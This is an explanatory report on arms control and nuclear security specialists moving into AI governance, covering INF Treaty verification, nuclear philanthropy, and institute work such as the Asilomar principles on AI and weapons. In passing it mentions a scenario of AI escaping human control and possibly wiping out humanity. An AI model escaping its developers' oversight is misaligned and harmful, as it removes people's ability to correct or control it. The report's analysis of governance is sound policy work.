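# Arms control and nuclear security experts in AI governance

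## What arms control specialists do

Arms control specialists are the diplomats, inspectors, physicists, analysts and scholars who write agreements about weapons, check whether states keep them, and study why some last and others collapse. Most learned this work on nuclear or chemical weapons. Some have since taken up AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes a two-day event in April 2026 at which about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked through data on past treaties with AI in mind.

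### Arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament

Arms control covers agreements by which states limit, ban or regulate weapons or their use. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, is a typical case: it capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and left both with large arsenals. (It has since expired, and nothing has replaced it.)

Nonproliferation is the effort to keep weapons, and the materials and knowledge needed to make them, from spreading. Its central agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons that join the treaty must accept safeguards. These are the accounting, monitoring and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

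Disarmament means giving up the weapons altogether. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, requires this, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) points out that the treaty also leaves the detailed checks, and even the choice of who would carry them out, to later negotiation.

The borders between these fields are loose. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts nonproliferation treaties and bans as kinds of arms control, and people often move between the fields. But the work differs with its aim. Safeguards inspectors mostly visit civilian plants, where the secrets worth protecting are commercial. Inspectors under a US–Russian treaty enter a rival's missile bases and, according to Mayhew and colleagues,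 may do only what the rules explicitly allow.

Arms control specialists' work depends on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The usual standard is an acceptable chance of detecting a significant violation, since specialists don't expect certainty. Each government decides for itself what "acceptable" and "significant" mean, then negotiates over both.

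### The professions

Treaty negotiators spend a lot of time on annexes. START I, the US–Soviet treaty of 1991, had a 74-page protocol on inspections alone, and negotiators had to argue over each procedure and counting rule in it. Nikolai Sokov, who co-wrote *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, did this kind of work on three missile treaties at the Soviet and then the Russian foreign ministry. Lawyers do much of the drafting. His co-author Laura Rockwood was the principal author of the Model Additional Protocol, the 1997 text that widened the IAEA's access beyond the sites a state declares.

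An IAEA inspector works like an auditor, comparing a state's declaration, a formal statement of what it holds or does, with what is physically there. The inspector takes samples, measures material, fixes seals to valves and containers, and reviews camera footage. A chemical weapons inspector works for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The job includes watching the destruction of stockpiles, visiting industrial plants that could make chemical weapons, and investigating reports of their use.

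Weapons-laboratory physicists build and test the instruments. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off neutrons and gamma rays that a detector can pick up from a few metres away, so a physicist can often identify a warhead without opening it. The inspecting side also has to trust that nobody has rigged the device, and the host has to trust that the readings don't reveal the warhead's design. Adam Bernstein, another co-author, spent nearly three decades working on detection technology at US national laboratories.

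Export-control analysts study licence applications, shipping records and company ownership to work out whether goods such as machine tools and chemicals are going to their declared destination. They rarely visit weapons sites. Much of what they review is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or harmful uses, so the buyer's identity often matters more than the item itself.

Strategy scholars use history to study why states kept some bans and broke others, and whether a proposed limit would make a crisis safer or more dangerous. The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, whose work the CNAS paper draws on, each reviewed past attempts to regulate weapons and tried to identify the conditions for success.

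### One treaty from start to finish

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how these jobs fit together. The treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Earlier nuclear treaties between the two countries had relied on each state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence (known as national technical means) to check compliance, and the INF Treaty added inspectors on the ground.

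The process began with an exchange of data between the two governments on 1 June 1988, the day the treaty took effect. According to Joseph Harahan's 1993 history of the American inspection agency, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, each government listed its missiles and launchers, their dimensions and weights, and the coordinates of every site to the second of latitude and longitude. Each also provided diagrams of the areas open to inspection.

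| Declared on 1 June 1988 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers | 289 | 825 |
| All items under the treaty | 2,332 | 5,439 |
| Sites | 31 | 130 |

Inspectors then flew to a fixed point of entry and only there announced which site they wanted to see. The hosts had nine hours to get the team to the site, and the inspection could last up to 24 hours. Between 1 July and 29 August 1988, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists copy of Harahan. Inspectors from both sides recorded a total of 7,681 items, 90 fewer than the two sides had declared. Votkinsk, a missile factory that had no inspection of this kind, might account for some of the gap.

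To check the missiles' declared dimensions, US Navy Commander John C. Williams led a team around six Soviet sites, picked one missile of each type at random and measured it. His figures became the reference for every later American inspection. According to Harahan's encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the inspecting officers included former military attachés, regional specialists and weapons experts, and sergeants translated.

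Before destroying missiles or launchers, a government had to give 30 days' notice and wait for the other side's inspectors to arrive. Crews cut up launchers and blew up missiles, and the Soviet Union destroyed 72 of its SS-20s by launching them, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Elimination Schedules* records. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, exactly the number they had declared three years earlier. This was a good result, but inspections of declared sites could only show that the declared missiles were gone, and finding any hidden elsewhere depended on satellites and spies.

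### Living at the factory gate

The treaty also banned new production, which was hard to verify. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. One measurable difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

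The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each post up to 30 resident inspectors outside one of the other's factories, around the clock, for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the inspectors could patrol the perimeter and check whatever came out of the gate, but they could not go inside. At the Soviet plant in Votkinsk, the Americans could measure and scan any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could look inside an opened canister. The United States had no equivalent plant, so for reciprocity it let the Soviets monitor a working rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987.

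Most of the inspection work was dull. At Magna, between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week, and for more than a year the Soviet team's only monitoring equipment was a measuring tape and a fixed rod. At Votkinsk, a contractor supplied up to 23 of the 30 Americans, including engineers, linguists, physician assistants and chefs, according to the Federation of American Scientists copy. Phyllis Sanders, a trauma nurse from California who arrived in 1991, worked 12-hour shifts watching traffic like everyone else. The inspectors lived on about two and a half acres and had to request permission to leave 24 hours ahead.

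Inspectors had to check that SS-25s in the field were not disguised SS-20s. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the two gave off different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors first took benchmark readings at a base for each missile type. On later visits they took readings from the outside of each canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that a missile was cleared if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened, regardless of its reading.

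The worst dispute of these years was over CargoScan, a large X-ray system the Americans had brought to Votkinsk to image railcars. Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to the storage of its tapes, and on 1 March 1990 they refused to let a missile go through it. The Americans watched the railcar until 9 March, when the Soviets moved it out of the American area. Two more missiles then left unscanned. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). Experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedure, and CargoScan was running by the end of the month.

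A treaty right was at stake, and restoring it took technicians and diplomats working together. No American claimed to have found an SS-20, and the inspectors had looked inside the first canister.

### Who decides that a state has cheated

Inspectors measure and report, but they don't rule on compliance. Under the INF Treaty, they sent their reports home, where officials compared them with other information and political leaders decided whether the other side was complying. Questions about procedure went to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body in Geneva. General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, acknowledged the limits of his inspectors' work in an interview on the Federation of American Scientists site, noting that the INF system was "not an anytime/anywhere regime".

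The way the treaty ended supports his view. In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had violated it with a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes the American case, in which Russia first tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at under 500 kilometres. Neither test looked like a violation by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

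Russia denied all this and said the maximum range was below 480 kilometres. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without progress, the United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. The right to inspect had expired in 2001. By the American account, the secret programme began a few years later, so inspectors never had a chance to inspect it.

Specialists disagree somewhat about the lesson. Mayhew and colleagues put much of the blame on the two governments for not fully using the commission, and they think disputes become harder to settle once they are public. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, puts more weight on politics and says compliance questions get resolved when both parties still want the treaty. The INF record fits the UNIDIR view better.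 In 1990 both governments wanted the treaty to work and settled the CargoScan dispute within weeks, but by 2016 one of them denied that there was anything to settle.

### AI governance, compute and companies

The INF negotiators dealt with missiles, which are easier to control than frontier models (AI models at or near the highest capability of their time). A missile is large, has one purpose, and in this case belonged to one of two governments, while a frontier model is a file that someone can copy in minutes or hours.

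Training such a model is far easier to see, because it takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that in practice comes from specialised chips in data centres. The chips leave factories, cross borders and draw electricity, so inspectors can count them and visit the sites that house them. This is the main reason people with an arms control background tend to start from compute when they look at AI. Counting chips is an imperfect check, though, because the technology is extremely dual-use and a count doesn't reveal what the chips are training. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons.

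The other big difference is that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build most frontier models, and companies own most of the data centres. A government would need to get information from these companies before it could declare what they hold. The INF Treaty offers a small precedent in the inspections at Magna, where the Hercules Corporation ran the plant. Harahan calls inspections at a private factory "extraordinary", even for an unprecedented treaty. But Hercules made rocket motors for the government's own missiles, whereas an AI company sells to the public and may have customers and data centres in dozens of countries.

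### Three groups that are easy to confuse

"Nuclear experts in AI governance" can mean three quite different sets of people:

- Specialists who changed field. They used to negotiate treaties, inspect plants or work in a weapons laboratory, and AI is now their main job.
- Specialists who added AI to a nuclear job. A researcher at a disarmament institute who writes one paper on AI and goes back to warheads belongs here, and so do many diplomats whose portfolio simply grew.
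- AI researchers who borrowed nuclear ideas. A computer scientist who reads about the IAEA and proposes something similar for data centres may have a very good proposal, but has never had to get a team through a factory gate.

To judge how much arms control experts influence AI governance, we have to distinguish them from people who only borrow their ideas. If a former inspector drafts the access rules for an AI agreement, that is some evidence that arms control experts shaped it. A software engineer who calls for an "IAEA for AI" is also using an idea from nuclear governance, but there may have been no expert involved. If we counted both cases as expert influence, we would find it almost everywhere.

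## Why they moved to AI

Arms control specialists had four main reasons to start working on AI. Nuclear funding shrank, governments almost stopped agreeing to treaties that included inspections, AI funders and companies wanted people who understood weapons, and some specialists thought they had a duty to help. There is good evidence that the nuclear field was in trouble, but the evidence on where its people went is much more limited. It suggests that more of them added AI to a nuclear job than left for a new one.

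### MacArthur leaves

Much of the independent research on reducing nuclear risk depends on a handful of private foundations. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) estimates their giving at about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from the MacArthur Foundation. The estimate uses data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, where Toma had worked.

In early 2021 MacArthur told its grantees that it was leaving the nuclear field. Its nuclear programme was one of four "Big Bets", large efforts with an end date, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. Outside evaluators had just reported that they could see no clear path from the grants to the results MacArthur wanted. The foundation had hoped that by 2025 countries would stop producing weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate existing stocks. Persbo and Seyle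 (2025) recount in *Reclaiming Relevance* that its board decided this was no longer realistic. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy that specialists had worked on the problem since the 1960s, and that nobody should have expected a breakthrough in five or ten years.

MacArthur softened its exit with about $30 million in final grants over three years, and the programme closed in 2024.

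Toma had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's withdrawal would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", which is hard to reconcile with her listing whether experts would move to different fields as an open question. She estimated a funding gap of only about $5 million after 2023, because she expected a newer funder, Longview Philanthropy, to give about $10 million a year. She worried less about the amount than about losing MacArthur's large, flexible, multi-year grants. Some of its grantees had few other major funders.

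Another possible replacement, the Future Fund, was going to put in about $10 million a year, according to *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The fund's money came from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022, and the planned funding never arrived.

### Did the brain drain happen?

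Foundations were leaving the field long before MacArthur did, for reasons unrelated to AI. Persbo and Seyle cite a count showing that the number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation pulled out in the 2000s.

Annual funding totals are patchy. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that cites the Peace and Security Funding Map, gives $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021. If these figures are right, funding fell steeply while MacArthur was still making grants, though late reporting by funders may account for some of the drop.

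The Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the largest private funder of nuclear security. It made seven awards on new technology and nuclear risk in October 2025 (*$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025), and twenty more in January 2026 (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2026).

Carnegie also leads a group of funders, including Longview, that started in April 2025 with a two-year commitment, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). The group's first awards gave 12 projects a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Eight of the 20 grants Carnegie made in January were its share of those awards. Counting those eight only once,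 the three sets of awards total about $13.9 million in four months.

That is close to what MacArthur used to give in a year, but at least one of the grants runs for two years. Carnegie was also a major funder before MacArthur left, which means much of this money does not replace MacArthur's. The figure excludes grants from other foundations.

People in the field disagree about how bad the funding situation is. Ploughshares' *Steadfast in a Fractured World* (2025) calls funding "dangerously low relative to the risks", though Ploughshares raises money for this cause and has a reason to stress the shortage. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that his group was "very stable". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a large Washington nonprofit, says that in 2025 it added a programme for working with Congress (NTI, 2026).

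The best evidence on departures comes from the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), for which evaluators interviewed 68 people. Nearly half of the ten core organisations that MacArthur had supported to the end had found some replacement money, but most were still worried. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. These are only a few people's impressions, and they don't include how many people left or where they went.

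Many people still want to do nuclear work. The consortium's first call drew nearly 500 applications for those 12 awards. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the promising proposals alone totaled more than $68 million, over twelve times what the consortium could fund. Many people seem to be still in the field but short of money, which gives them a reason to leave but doesn't show that they have.

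Toma was right about the squeeze, and some people did leave. But it remains unproven that the loss was "massive," as she described it, or that many people moved from nuclear work into AI.

### Fewer treaties to verify

Money was only part of the problem for people whose skill is writing and checking treaties. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University. They sorted them into four levels of oversight:

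- An independent body has access rights and can confirm what states report.
- States report on themselves and nobody checks.
- States can raise concerns with each other, but nothing binding follows.
- There is no oversight at all, which is the case for nearly 40 percent of the agreements.

States concluded 17 new agreements of the first kind in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

The count came out of the same two-day event in Uppsala that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, and it is fairly rough. For example, Wan and colleagues list the SALT agreements of the 1970s among the achievements of an era of independent inspection, although SALT had no inspectors. They also count new agreements, while most inspectors work under old ones, and IAEA and OPCW inspectors still have plants to visit. The lack of new treaties probably hurt negotiators and specialists in US–Russian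 inspections more than them.

New START, one of the two agreements from the 2010s, expired on 5 February 2026, and according to Longview Philanthropy no successor is under negotiation. The work had largely stopped well before then. The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Toma saw no prospect of a follow-on treaty as early as June 2022. The expiry itself came too late to explain moves into AI before 2026, but specialists had years of warning.

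Some were drawn to AI because it might lead to new treaties. Wan and colleagues think strong verification becomes possible when rivals have a lot to lose from cheating and no other way to detect it, and they suspect military AI may be nearing that point. They want willing states to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons outside the UN forum, where any government can block a text. A group of states began negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions this way in 2007. The United States, Russia and China never signed it, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since.

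### Who wanted their expertise

AI companies created openings for weapons specialists when they began to write safety policies. Andrew Jones's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (2025), a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a London security think tank, points to voluntary frameworks at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These cover catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. A company that promises to check whether its model could help someone build a weapon needs people who can tell which of the model's answers would be useful. Government testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute have the same need.

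The role of funders is better documented. The largest grant was $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. It funds 18 months of work on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biosecurity, military autonomy and cyber security (Federation of American Scientists, *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus*, 2024). The Future of Life Institute also recommended $242,981 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank that works on nuclear risk and AI (Future of Life Institute, *Institute for Security and Technology*, 2025).

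The *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) from Founders Pledge, a charity that channels entrepreneurs' donations, lists two smaller grants that paid arms control people to work directly on advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology received $140,000 to plan US–China talks on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The Arms Control Negotiation Academy, which trains negotiators, received $100,000 to add AI to its curriculum.

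Carnegie's AI grants are more closely tied to nuclear weapons. It gave $500,000 to the Arms Control Association and two partners, the European Leadership Network and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, for safety recommendations on AI in nuclear operations. (The Center also received general support from the Future of Life Institute, according to the institute's *2025 Grants*.) Carnegie gave another $400,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology for a training course. Longview's nuclear fund also gives particular attention to the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons.

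These six grants come to about $2.9 million, spread over more than a year. That's too little to draw a whole profession away from nuclear work, whatever AI companies may pay individuals. Much of the money also pays nuclear specialists to study how AI affects nuclear weapons, which keeps them in nuclear policy. The work Founders Pledge funds is a bigger change, because the talks are about AI itself.

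### The argument from experience

Some specialists moved, or want others to move, because they think managing one catastrophic technology prepares people to help manage another. Jones argues that, like nuclear technology, AI has civilian benefits that nobody wants to give up and could cause harm on a huge scale. He says governments and companies should therefore draw on nuclear experts' decades of experience in managing escalation, designing institutions and building norms between rivals.

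Jones thinks nuclear experts could help AI companies improve their policies on CBRN risks and bring company staff into unofficial and semi-official talks between rival countries. He also suggests that export controls on AI could borrow from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments coordinate rules on nuclear exports. He thinks AI experts might listen, since they reportedly trust international and non-governmental organisations more than private companies.

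He accepts that nuclear weapons are unique in their destructive power. He also grants the main objections to copying nuclear governance: states don't control AI, there are no reliable tools for verifying limits on it, and it is harder to contain. He answers that the uniqueness of the challenge is "a reason to lead".

Jones's argument is only partly convincing. He lists verification tools among the lessons of the nuclear age, but he has just conceded that AI lacks such tools. Experience of inspecting missile bases is not much use to a government that has no agreed way to tell what a data centre is training. His case is stronger for diplomatic skills, such as keeping talks going between governments that distrust each other, because those depend less on the technology. He also credits global governance with preventing any further use of nuclear weapons. Supporters of deterrence would credit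 fear of retaliation, and it is hard to separate the two effects using the historical record.

Conviction is also hard to separate from money as a reason for moving to AI. When the Federation of American Scientists announced a $1.5 million grant for AI work, its chief executive, Daniel Correa, said the Federation was founded to understand how new technology will change the world. That is credible, since scientists set it up in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, but the grant also gave it a financial reason to work on AI.

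### How far they have moved

The figures above cover dollars, applications and treaties, not how many specialists changed jobs. Estimates of that number have to rest on individual careers and on the programmes that funders created.

Not everyone moved from nuclear security to AI. Matthew Gentzel, who helps run Longview's nuclear fund, previously worked as a policy researcher with OpenAI and at the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. His colleague Carl Robichaud led nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie for more than a decade and still makes nuclear grants.

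The new programmes suggest that most specialists have not moved. Founders Pledge justified its grant to the negotiation academy by saying that most arms control experts were "largely unaware" of how fast AI was progressing. Carnegie Corporation of New York made a similar complaint about the technical knowledge of nuclear experts in universities and civil society in its record of the training grant, *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*. Both funders were describing a problem they were paying to fix, so they may have overstated it. Still, Carnegie's course is for 25 to 30 mid-career nuclear specialists a year, and it would make little sense if most of them already worked on AI. Jones's appeal also suggests that most have not moved. In April 2025 he wrote that nuclear experts were already engaging with AI in military settings, but he was still asking them to look beyond it.

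## Nonproliferation institutes that took on AI

Most nuclear specialists have stayed in nuclear work, but several of the institutes that employ them now have AI programmes. An institute can start working on AI much more easily than a person can change careers, because it can hire one senior person or hold a conference without reassigning anyone else.

### How an institute takes on a new subject

Mission statements are often broad enough to include new subjects. A mission defined by the size of the harm can cover almost any dangerous technology. Manhattan Project scientists founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 to warn about nuclear weapons. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, the magazine now covers "all human-caused existential threats", including climate change, biosecurity and AI.

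The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) set up a programme called FutureSafe in early 2025. Its leader, Dimitri Kusnezov, was a theoretical physicist who had been chief scientist of the US agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal. He had also been the Energy Department's deputy under secretary for AI, according to NTI's *Announcing FutureSafe*.

FutureSafe's main study began because NTI's science advisers worried that fast commercial innovation might undermine a US nuclear modernisation plan that mostly replaces Cold War weapons with newer ones. According to NTI's *The Convergence of AI and Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Security*, staff held 30 structured interviews with experts on nuclear security and new technology, asking what could lead to nuclear use, what could prevent it, and who should pay for and govern the remedies. Shaw, Williams and colleagues reported the results in *Nuclear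 Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* in November 2025.

Other institutes applied their existing resources to AI. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, published a special issue of its journal, *The Nonproliferation Review*, on AI and weapons of mass destruction. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held an event centered on its database of arms control agreements.

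### Does the work move in stages?

The dates of the institutes' published work don't show a common sequence of AI topics. A natural sequence would have been to begin with AI in nuclear command, meaning the systems leaders use to detect an attack and order a launch, then study whether AI could help someone build a weapon, and eventually treat frontier models as a danger in themselves.

Two Washington groups have focused mostly on AI in nuclear command. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an editorial for the Arms Control Association, Kimball (2026) mentions self-improving AI as something that would make nuclear war more likely. He wants nuclear-armed states to keep human control over launch decisions, report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and accept independent audits. He also wants talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards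 nuclear escalation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has written about early warning, where it fears that automation will leave leaders less time to decide.

NTI went in nearly the opposite order. Its biology programme was already working on international rules for AI in the life sciences in 2024, according to its February 2025 letter introducing FutureSafe (NTI, 2025). Its major study of AI and nuclear weapons didn't come out until November 2025. The Federation of American Scientists took up several kinds of risk at once, all covered by its 2024 grant from the Future of Life Institute.

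Uppsala began with the question of how inspectors could check a treaty on AI itself, which researchers discussed at its April 2026 event. The Bulletin held a public discussion of AI as an existential risk in November 2025.

An institute's earlier work seems to be a better guide to where it starts on AI. Groups that lobby on nuclear policy began with nuclear command, NTI's biologists began with engineered viruses, and a centre with a treaty database began with treaties. The James Martin Center studies how weapons spread, and its best-known AI paper before 2026 was about whether AI could help states acquire nuclear weapons. The center now also studies AI companies' obligations to the rest of the world, but only where nuclear or biological weapons are involved.

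### The Asilomar process

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) held a conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove on 8 and 9 April 2026. More than 100 people attended from AI companies, US national laboratories, foreign ministries, universities and think tanks, according to the center's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). The organisers meant it to start a continuing "Asilomar process".

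The organisers of the 2026 meeting chose the venue deliberately. In 1975 biologists met there to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and that meeting became a symbol of scientists regulating themselves. The comparison is limited because many of the biologists could restrain their own experiments, whereas the 2026 organisers study weapons and have no say over when a company releases a model.

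The agenda in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026) began with how AI changes the chances of states and terrorists getting nuclear or biological weapons. It then covered ways to reduce those risks, including industry self-regulation and better red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. AI's effect on escalation in a crisis came on the second day. One discussion question was whether AI could be developed "with a conscience".

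Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, set out the theory behind the process. Traditional treaties limit things that states can define, count and monitor. AI fits this approach poorly because its largest effects may come through the systems it changes, such as a warning network or a biology laboratory. They therefore want restraint to begin before companies release a dangerous capability or nuclear planners start to depend on it.

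They also doubt that existing forums can act in time. Negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deleted every reference to AI from the draft final document, then failed to agree on a document.

#### Between extinction and the bomb in a cave

Shaw and colleagues think that debate about AI and weapons is too focused on two scenarios. In one, AI escapes human control and perhaps wipes out humanity. In the other, which they call the "bomb in a cave", terrorists or a technically weak state use a chatbot to build a weapon they could not have built alone. They accept that the second fear is legitimate, especially for biological weapons, but think most of the risk lies elsewhere.

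They argue that building a nuclear bomb takes fissile material, precision manufacturing and usually testing, none of which a model's advice supplies. AI might still help engineers past a particular bottleneck in a state that already has most of what it needs. It might also help a nuclear-armed state design better warheads, or convince its leaders in a crisis that they have a brief chance to strike first. In biology, they worry about "cloud laboratories", where customers run experiments remotely, because monitors may not know where to look until risky work is well advanced.

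This is a reasonable correction to the terrorist scenario, and it puts attention on states, which arms control specialists know best. Their case against the extinction scenario is much weaker, because they call it speculation without explaining why a model escaping its developers' control is less likely than the dangers they study. They also still describe extinction as a danger of nuclear and biological weapons in their own principles.

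#### Seven principles

The conference secretariat published seven principles on 18 June 2026. In the text by Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, they come to this:

1. AI must strengthen the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons.
2. Humans must keep meaningful control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.
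3. AI governance must support nonproliferation and strategic stability, including through confidence-building measures.
4. AI developers must help to foresee and manage the risks, which includes assessing new capabilities before release.
5. Monitoring and verification that use AI must be explainable, and humans must stay accountable for the judgments.
6. Governance must include the whole world, and limits on access should come with efforts to reduce the reasons states want dangerous capabilities.
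7. AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The most demanding detail is in the second principle, which says that governments should deploy new surveillance and nuclear command systems only when someone has shown that the systems reduce the risk of nuclear use. The military would have to prove this about a kind of war that has never happened. A government could agree with the principle and still argue for years over what counts as proof.

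The fourth principle matters most for AI companies, but it is vague. Developers should "support stronger oversight as risks increase", but Berke and colleagues set no threshold at which a company must hold back a model and do not say who would check. The text resembles the preamble to an arms control treaty without the annexes that would set out the details, though they describe it as a first statement, open to refinement.

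#### What the companies have agreed to

Some companies have taken part in the process. Richard Johnson of OpenAI, a former Pentagon official, and Paige Kunkle of Google DeepMind spoke in the sessions on reducing risk. The programme lists no speaker from Anthropic, though its staff may have been in the audience.

Shaw and colleagues also write that "several leading AI companies" and multiple states have endorsed the need for a continuing process, but they don't name any of them. Endorsing the need for more meetings doesn't mean accepting the principles, which the secretariat adopted in its own name. The five listed authors all have posts at the James Martin Center, and no company signed the published text.

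AI executives are willing to sign some public statements. Semafor reported in *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called in June 2026 for laws to stop people using AI to make bioweapons. They were asking governments to act, which is easier than promising outsiders a say over their own companies' releases.

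The organisers know this is difficult. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) complain that the industry "has often stopped short" of restricting its own valuable models. They give an exception, which was Anthropic's own decision. On 7 April, the day before the conference opened, the company announced that it was limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws.

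Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum where developers and security experts decide together which new capabilities need scrutiny or limits. They argue that companies are likely to notice a capability first, while weapons experts are better placed to judge whether it creates a real danger. This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on companies showing outsiders what their unreleased models can do, and nothing published so far commits them to doing so.

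The James Martin Center plans a second conference for April 2027, with the UN institute UNIDIR and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The organisers want more participants from outside the West, and more firms and investors that don't yet think nuclear and biological restraint is their job. A named company agreeing to a specific threshold would be a better sign of progress than attendance.

### The other institutes

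NTI has the broadest programme of the group. At the Munich Security Conference in 2025, its biology staff ran an exercise in which extremists used AI to engineer a virus that caused a pandemic. The officials and technologists who took part concluded that such misuse was a plausible near-term risk, according to NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026). NTI then launched the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings AI companies together with scientists and governments. In June 2025 the forum issued a statement calling for safeguards. The signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark.

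Its later work is more practical. NTI has set up a working group with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, on how to test models for dangerous biological abilities. This is closer to everyday AI safety work than anything in the Asilomar principles. The members come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that develop or run such tests.

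NTI's president left in June 2025, a new chief executive arrived in November, and the biology programme has a new head. Kusnezov's position is unclear, because the Asilomar programme calls him "recently" an NTI vice president in one place and lists him under NTI in another. The FutureSafe report's lead author, Douglas Shaw, was an independent consultant by April 2026 and is now a nonresident scholar at the James Martin Center.

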